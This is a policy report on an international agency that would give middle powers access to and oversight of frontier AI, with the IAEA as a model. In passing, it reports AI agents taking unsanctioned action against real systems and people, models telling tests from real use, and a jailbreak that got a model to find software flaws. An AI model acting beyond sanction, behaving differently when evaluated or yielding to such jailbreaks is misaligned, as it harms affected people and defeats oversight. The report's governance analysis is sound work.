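# An international agency for access to and oversight of frontier AI: the case of states outside the United States and China

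## What are states asking for when they ask for access and oversight?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models, which can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. Businesses, hospitals and ministries elsewhere use them on terms that the companies set and the companies' home governments can change.

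Proposals for an international body to strengthen other states' position go back several years. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested a body for superintelligent AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear energy. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Such proposals combine requests to keep using the models, to examine them, and to have a say in what happens to them. Which of these a state can get depends on when in a model's life cycle it can intervene.

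### From a training run to a user abroad

Building a frontier model requires compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. According to Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the American firm Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI. The chip maker, the government that licenses the chip's export, the data centre's owner and the state where the data centre stands can therefore each hold up a model before it exists.

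Training takes months. The company runs tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of text) through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A second phase, post-training, refines the model for particular kinds of task. Recent gains come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 30 writers. An inspector who watched only the initial training would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable. Outsiders see little of either phase. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest recent models. The government with legal power over the company, here called the supplier state, can demand such information. Other governments have to ask for it or make disclosure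 a condition of selling in their market.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download, in which case the model is called open-weight. Once the weights have been downloaded, neither the company nor its government can recall the copies. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

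Before release, the company tests the model and sometimes lets a government institute test it too. In 2025, several companies added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The company still decides whether to release the model, unless its government steps in.

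Most users reach a closed model over the internet. Their software sends a request to a data centre, where chips run the model and return an answer, and the company keeps control of the weights. Access of this kind, through a programming interface (API), was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted. The company can log requests, refuse them, close an account or withdraw the model, and the supplier state can order it to do any of these. The user's own government can forbid or restrict the service at home, but it has no comparable way to make a foreign company keep providing it.

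### How few hold the means

By the most widely circulated estimate, around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity is in the United States and China. The estimate comes from *Capability club*, which the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published in early 2026. *Capability club* also counts 73 cutting-edge models from those two countries in 2024, against 13 from all other countries combined.

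The compute figure fits Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported, from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world. The earlier estimate adds up clusters and the later one traces where chips went, so the lower shares for the United States and China are not good evidence that compute is spreading.

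Counting AI chips by location also overstates how much computing power the rest of the world controls. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's total, but its owner is subject to US jurisdiction. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia attributes around 15% of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support for national ends. Epoch AI notes that companies rather than states appear to own most of the chips even in these projects.

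The newer count of notable models, which covers 2025, has 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI takes these numbers from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, and a model whose developers come from two countries can count twice. "Notable" is also broader than "frontier", since a model can enter the list for being widely cited.

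*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies frontier developers using the threshold in a 2025 Californian law, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. None of the twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, has a frontier developer by that measure. The study names France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere as borderline cases, but both are estimated to have used less compute than the threshold.

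### Access, oversight and control

Access is the ability to use a model. A state can have it as a customer, an early tester or a holder of the model's weights, and these give it very different standing. As a customer, a state or its firms pay for a service and get what the company chooses to sell. As an early tester, a government institute works with a model before the public does, or with its protections switched off. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading American closed models. To measure the most the closed models could do, the institutes ran them without their system-level protections, which ordinary customers cannot do. As a holder of weights, a state runs the model on its own machines, and no foreign company or government can switch it off.

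Holding a model's weights is the best position for continuity of service, but the models that states can download have been less capable than those they cannot. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the July comparison, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, which states can download, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The comparison covers one narrow field, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is shrinking.

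Oversight is the right and ability to examine and report on how a model is built, tested and used. Control is the power to make or block decisions about a model's training, release or continued service. A state can have access, oversight or control without having the other two.

Customers have access without oversight. A ministry that pays for a model learns nothing about the training data and has no vote on the next version. Downloading the weights changes this less than one might expect, because the weights result from training but don't record how it was done. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code.

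Government testing bodies normally have oversight without control. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every government evaluation body in their sample was set up without the power to act on its findings. The UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people, and it published an account of them in July 2026. Publishing the account was a form of oversight, but the institute would need control to order a developer to hold the model back. Oversight need not bring access either, since an inspector can read a company's test records while every firm in the inspector's country remains cut off from the model.

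A government can control a model without inspecting or using it, because it can act through the company's legal duties. In June 2026, for example, a licensing order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone, including Americans.

Control can also be partial. Woodward and Rogoyski think many states can control where a model runs, on whose data and for what purpose, but that most cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A government that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre has a good deal of control over that copy but none over how frontier models are developed.

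### Who is asking

In this debate, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough economic, technical or diplomatic weight to bargain. ECFR lists the EU and the "like-minded economies" of Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues define the group more broadly, as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but carry weight as markets, regional rule-makers or participants in negotiations. Their definition also includes Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about an agency, since a Nigerian rule that neighbouring countries copy can matter to a company more than Nigeria's income would suggest.

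Rich middle powers already pay for frontier models, and mostly want assurance of access. ECFR puts guaranteed access first and sees two ways to get it. These countries could form a special relationship with one of the superpowers, which that superpower could use to coerce them, or they could build their own models, which is probably too expensive for any one of them. ECFR also concedes that most middle powers are currently uninterested in working together on governance and regulation, citing Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch approach. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to build an oversight agency on their support. The legal record is slightly more encouraging. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of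 those provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions studied outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Poorer states often need more than a guarantee against sudden cut-off, which is worth little if their firms cannot afford the service or the model handles their main language badly. Schwab and colleagues observe that much national AI policy aims at a fair share of the benefits, through compute, skills, local-language ability and domestic industry, and that for many governments this is the more pressing concern. Poorer states also have fewer suppliers to choose from. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries left to choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, dependent on technology "they neither develop nor fully control".

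What states ask for depends on their size as well as their income. Singapore and Rwanda, whose economies have little in common, wrote an *AI Playbook for Small States* for a forum of 108 countries with fewer than ten million people each, and presented it at the UN in September 2024. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the playbook as a way for small states to seek sovereignty through coalitions that pool their demand and talent.

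Poorer states still care about oversight. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the twenty-jurisdiction study. But they have lacked a place in negotiations. When the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation, negotiated its 2024 treaty on AI, eleven non-member states took part, of which five were Latin American and the others were rich. No African state took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee only in 2025, as observers, when the text was already open for signature.

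### Seven kinds of institution, and the three that matter here

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models by the job each institution would do.

| Model | Main job | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish agreed facts for policymakers | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
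| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring governments closer to a common response | G7, OECD |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and help states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitor, inspect, license or prohibit | IAEA inspections |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warn of crises and coordinate the reaction | Financial Stability Board |
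| International joint research | Build or discover something together | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Supply a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

The scientific, political and emergency institutional models could all be useful to states outside the superpowers, but none would by itself let a state use or inspect an AI model. The remaining four can be grouped into three kinds of body.

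An oversight body combines coordination with enforcement, and proposals for one vary a great deal in strength. Trager and others would have an international organisation certify countries' own regulators, with trade barriers against countries that fail certification. The OpenAI founders' version would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company may deploy a model. The power to restrict deployment is control, even if the agency is called an oversight body.

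A body that distributes access can do so without conditions, as vaccine programmes do, or with them, as the IAEA does with its reserve of nuclear fuel. Ho and others propose a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems with pooled money from member states, development programmes or AI companies. Stafford and Trager describe a possible bargain in which a country far ahead in AI shares the technology and those far behind stop trying to race it. Maas and Villalobos report that the main worry about such schemes is that a body that shares enough to be useful may also spread dangerous capabilities. Many of the familiar examples come from aid to poor countries, so they address affordability better than the risk that a supplier state will withdraw access.

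A body that builds a model jointly would give its members access, oversight and control, but only for that model. American and Chinese companies would continue to develop their own. A few proposals try to close that gap by making the joint project a monopoly. Under one of them, the Multilateral AGI Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and a moratorium would stop everyone else from developing AI above a set level of compute. Dewey suggested a similar monopoly but admitted that it might be politically intractable.

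Researchers have not settled whether one organisation should do more than one of these jobs. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* argues that the problems are too varied and the superpowers too much at odds for any single body, and proposes a set of overlapping institutions with different members. But a bargain in which states accept inspection in return for supply is harder to strike if one organisation inspects and another controls the supply. The IAEA does both, and Maas and Villalobos name it as the precedent for a dual mandate.

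## How secure is other countries' access to frontier AI today?

In 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to American frontier models through a legal order to one company, informal requests to others and new rules on chip exports. Foreign users got most of their access back within weeks. But they had little part in either the cuts or the restorations, and they got the most capable models last or not at all.

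### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both those who repair software and those who attack it. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had protections strong enough for a general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the organisations used the model to scan their own code, and by the end of May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

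On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, which its announcement did not name. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of fourteen from the Financial Times, which relied on one person familiar with the matter: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All but India are high-income countries, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Samsung and NATO also joined, according to the Financial Times as cited by 9to5Mac (2026).

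Anthropic chose organisations, not states, for the programme. It looked for those whose code could do the most damage if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A national power company's participation gave its government no right to use the model and no assurance that the company would keep its access.

The US government had influence over the list even before it used any legal power. It had earlier told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic said the larger June expansion followed several weeks of work with the government and others.

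### The order of 12 June

Also on 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It asked developers to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release, but companies could decline. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) notes that the order said the United States was not creating a licensing regime for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed licensing on two AI models.

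The two models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong protections, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both under export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or nationals. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models and threatened financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lawyers writing in The National Law Review call this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

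In export control, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is called a "deemed export". The June directive worked the same way. It covered every foreign national, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking traffic from abroad would not have been enough to comply, because a French engineer in California was also off limits, and it would have cut off an American in Paris. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests also come through a company's coding tool or sales platform, on behalf of employees whose passports Anthropic never sees. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

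An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its protections with unusual prompts. Officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. By this account, allies lost access partly so that the United States could protect itself first. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* gives a competing explanation.

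Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found the technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

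Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while it was trying to get that product back on sale, though it reports that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that Fable 5's protections were extraordinarily strong. If the comparison with Kimi K2.7 is right, the order denied British and Japanese firms a capability that a Chinese model already had. But the government may have worried less about this technique than about what someone might find next, and Anthropic conceded that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

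Anthropic asked for the US government's power to stop a release to be set out in statute, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Even on these terms, the government could cut off foreign customers, though they would have clearer warning of when it might.

Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked the administration to exempt British nationals and companies, and it refused. An official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (*Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). Neither the British government's close security relationship with Washington nor its institute's testing of Fable 5 before release changed its position under the order.

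### GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and one for science policy, wanted the model to go first to a small set of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June.

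It is hard to say how voluntary this was. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic decline a request to pause and then receive an order. In a blog post quoted in the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, partly because it kept tools from "global partners". It cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release, which it expected within weeks. Unlike with Fable 5, foreign customers did not lose a service they were already using, but they could not tell when the new one would arrive.

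It was also unclear which US office other governments should ask about access. KEYT (2026) reported that the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, while the review framework promised in the executive order did not yet exist. A foreign ministry trying to secure its country's access could have reached an understanding with one office and then found that another had the power to decide.

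The government lifted its controls on Anthropic in stages. On 26 June it let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide, 19 days after the shutdown. The international Glasswing partners did not get Mythos 5 back that day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend access to the rest of the programme.

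To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that detects and blocks risky requests. By Anthropic's figures, it stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to major new models and their protections, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research and advance copies of its threat reports. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Customers in other countries therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms that Anthropic had agreed with the US government.

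Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's handling of these models volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. The criticism is fair for June. Within four weeks, the US government disclaimed licensing, licensed two models, and then dropped the licences. Congress passed no new law in that time that would explain the changes.

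### Testing access: the British case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. It was one of the bodies that tried to break Fable 5's protections in the weeks before its launch. In September, the voluntary agreements stopped working reliably.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, an update to Mythos 5, for approved partners only. AISI did not receive it. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic said nobody outside the United States had the model. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit.

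Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an official said the administration wanted to review models and secure American systems before partners received them. Officials had given much the same reason in June.

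The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either American testers had tested Astra first, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

It is unclear from the dates whether the White House kept Mythos 5.1 from the British, though Mint comes close to saying so. News of the missing tests appeared about two weeks before news of the request, and by then British officials had offered the Financial Times a different interpretation, a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The difference matters in practice because Britain can lobby the White House to withdraw a request, but has to persuade Anthropic if the company made the choice.

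Britain lobbied, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI models before release, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited several weeks of talks, including a gathering of AI developers that King Charles III hosted in Scotland and meetings at the UN General Assembly, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

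He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his announcement is not evidence that AISI has received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond that model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The September request may therefore have delayed some tests without preventing them.

Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. He based that confidence on conversations the government had held, and did not cite a treaty, a contract or a published American policy. Another official in Washington could presumably repeat the September request, and Britain would then have to hold the same conversations again.

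Other allies had less access to begin with. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, started testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and three months after the model's release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with a newer version.

### The chip route

A state that wants to avoid depending on foreign models has to buy chips, and most advanced chips come under US export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and sorted countries into tiers with different terms. The rule also controlled the export of advanced models' weights, which directly affected whether a foreign state could ever hold a copy of a closed American model.

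The rule hardly operated. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. The rule stayed in the regulations until the bureau formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, along with its tiers and its control on weights, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

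The replacement still treats countries differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk that buyers will divert them. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement. In the first five countries, recipients with an American parent company are exempt, subject to reporting. A Malaysian firm therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned firm in Malaysia can install without one. In these five countries, the rule favours American-owned data centres, over which the host countries have less control.

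Another part of the rule applies everywhere, including in allied countries. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre it knows will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A German operator can still buy American chips, but its choice of customers now affects whether the supplier needs a licence.

The bureau published the chip rule and gave the public 60 days to comment, so states can at least read it, whereas the June order reached Anthropic as a letter late on a Friday. The practical difference was smaller than this suggests, because the chip rule took effect on the day it was published. But Katten describes a 90-day transition for existing arrangements, which is more warning than Fable 5's users had.

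### How much did the interruptions matter?

The June shutdown was less severe for most users than the headlines suggested, because every other Anthropic model stayed available. These included Claude Opus 4.8, the company's strongest general model until Fable 5 came out that week. Businesses could switch to Opus 4.8, though lawyers writing in The National Law Review warned them to check their contracts and sector rules first. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations are likely to have depended on it. American customers also lost access, which put the government under domestic pressure to settle quickly, so an order affecting only foreigners might have lasted longer.

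The episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States would cut an ally off from frontier AI altogether. The United States has not withdrawn a company's whole range of models from any ally, and officials justified their actions in June and September on security grounds, not by any demand on the countries affected. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) argues that models and chips are becoming instruments of American influence. That may prove right, but so far there is better evidence that the United States is putting its own security first than that it is seeking concessions from allies in return for access.

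The legal side is more worrying for other states. The June letter named two models, but the reported reasoning would not rule out a later letter naming many more. Britain, which has about as strong a claim to special treatment as any country, asked for an exemption in June and did not get one. It was given testing access when it asked in the autumn, though no published change in the rules explains the different outcome. A House of Commons committee has since warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", as the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* reports. Countries with less influence in Washington have more reason to worry, since persuasion was the only remedy that worked.

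The delays also mattered more for Mythos than for Fable. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, possibly without protections against misuse. Defenders had that long to repair their software. The 19 days without Fable 5 took up about 5–10% of that period, and ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 took up 25–50%. Foreign Glasswing partners could continue their repairs with the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Organisations outside the programme, including nearly all those in poorer countries, had neither Mythos model.

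## What does the IAEA do, and how far does the comparison hold?

Britain recovered its early access to American models by persuasion. Supporters of an international agency want rules instead, and they usually point to the IAEA, the nuclear agency in Vienna. The comparison is attractive because the IAEA both helps countries obtain nuclear technology and inspects how they use it. But it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas most proposals for an AI agency would have it inspect the countries that lead in AI.

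### The nuclear bargain

The IAEA began as a plan to share nuclear material. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, US President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) conceded that the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended several years earlier and that other countries would eventually learn to make them. He proposed that the governments most involved, including the Soviet Union, contribute natural uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard this stock and allocate it to farming, medicine and electricity generation, especially in places short of power.

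Eisenhower thought the plan's great virtue was that governments could start before they had agreed on worldwide inspection. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, had asked for international control from the outset and failed. An AI agency that followed Eisenhower's sequence would first supply models or compute, then add inspection once states had come to value the supply.

The Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in 1956 and took effect in 1957, tied assistance to inspection. A state that wants the agency's help with a nuclear project must agree not to use that help for any military purpose and must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures that detect diversion of nuclear material. For these projects, Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to the people who handle the material. If the state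 breaks the agreement and fails to correct the breach, the agency can stop the assistance and withdraw what it supplied.

Under Article IX, members supply material voluntarily, deciding how much to offer and agreeing the terms with the agency. Once a member has made an offer, it must deliver the material to another member when the agency asks, and it needs approval from the agency's Board of Governors to change the quantity. A state that committed compute or model access on these terms would give up some of its freedom to choose who received it. The large bank of material that Eisenhower described never formed, however, and the agency's present fuel reserve came decades later.

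The Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board picks 13 for their advanced nuclear technology, with at least one from each of eight world regions, and the full membership elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote, a simple majority decides most questions, and no member has a veto. Countries outside the United States and China might find this structure the most useful part of the Statute to copy, because the elected members outnumber the leading states, which have nearly permanent seats.

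The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) turned inspection from a condition of assistance into a general duty. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards on all the material in their peaceful nuclear activities. It also bars every party from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Exporters therefore help enforce the treaty, because a state that refuses inspections will have trouble buying fuel.

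In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, all parties, including those with nuclear weapons, must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Neither article sets an amount, a price or a deadline, so these promises are hard to measure, while inspectors can check the duties that states without nuclear weapons accepted. At a treaty meeting in 2024, those states expressed growing frustration over the lack of progress on disarmament, according to UNODA's yearbook.

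An AI agreement that promised access in Article IV's terms would have the same weakness. A country that received last year's model, or this year's at a price its hospitals could not pay, would struggle to show a breach. Article V of the NPT is more exact. It covers peaceful nuclear explosions, a service that no state now offers, and says the price must be as low as possible and exclude any charge for research and development. A similar clause in an AI agreement would matter to poorer states because frontier models cost so much to develop.

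IAEA results for 2024 show that inspections cover some states more fully than others. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements covering all their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had agreements covering only particular items. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states let inspectors into selected facilities under voluntary agreements, which also allow these states to withdraw material from safeguards.

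An agency that inspected frontier developers would reverse this arrangement. Most inspections would take place in the United States and China, because most other members have no frontier developer. The other members could not offer technology in exchange for inspection, as the nuclear suppliers did, because the inspected states would already have it. The nuclear bargain better fits a scheme in which other states accept checks on how they use powerful models in return for dependable access. But that scheme would give those states no information about how companies build the models.

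### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin when a state declares what nuclear material it has. The operator of each facility draws up a Physical Inventory Listing. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes this as an itemised list giving the type, quantity, form and location of all the material there, with any changes since the last report.

The agency then checks whether the figures balance:

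material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If a count finds 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, and the cause could be measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran by letter in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

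The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or tampered with equipment, and a camera records movements nearby. In 2023 the agency verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras, according to IAEA figures.

Inspectors visit to compare the records with what is physically there. They count and measure items and collect samples for laboratories to analyse. In 2023 they carried out 3,136 verifications in the field and took 600 environmental samples, which can reveal traces of material that an operator has moved or concealed. The system is small for a worldwide one. According to the IAEA, its safeguards department had 858 staff and a regular budget of €152 million in 2022, and its core group of regularly deployed inspectors numbers about 275.

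To look for anything a state has kept out of its declarations and accounts, the agency relies on the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives it more information and lets it visit more places. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

Even with the protocol, ruling out hidden material is slow. In 2024 the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion about the remaining 15, which had little or no nuclear material and used an outdated form of agreement.

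Analysts also compare official figures with outside information. Krawec describes an internal database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, with labels that analysts then correct by hand. The agency's strength is that its sources overlap, so a state that wants to hide a diversion must make its declaration match the camera footage, samples and satellite images.

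When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also cut off assistance and ask for material back. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all countries, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

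### Which tools have an AI counterpart?

Krawec maps 24 of the IAEA's tools to AI and assesses each for technical difficulty, need for international cooperation, political interest and time required. She discusses open-source monitoring, voluntary reporting and inventory listings at length. The table adds AI counterparts for the other main steps of safeguards.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Position in late 2026 |
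|---|---|---|
| Open-source monitoring | Public database of models, chips and data centres | Exists in part; Krawec rates a full version highly feasible |
| Voluntary reporting | Published test results, incident reports and audits | Exists at each developer's discretion; rated medium |
| Inventory listing | Register of the hardware in each data centre | Proposed; rated low |
| Material accounting | Matching chips made against chips sold, installed and scrapped | Proposed |
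| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof chips and cryptographic signatures on data | Proposed |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors in data centres | Proposed |
| Laboratory samples | Evaluation of models | Exists in national institutes, mostly by voluntary agreement |
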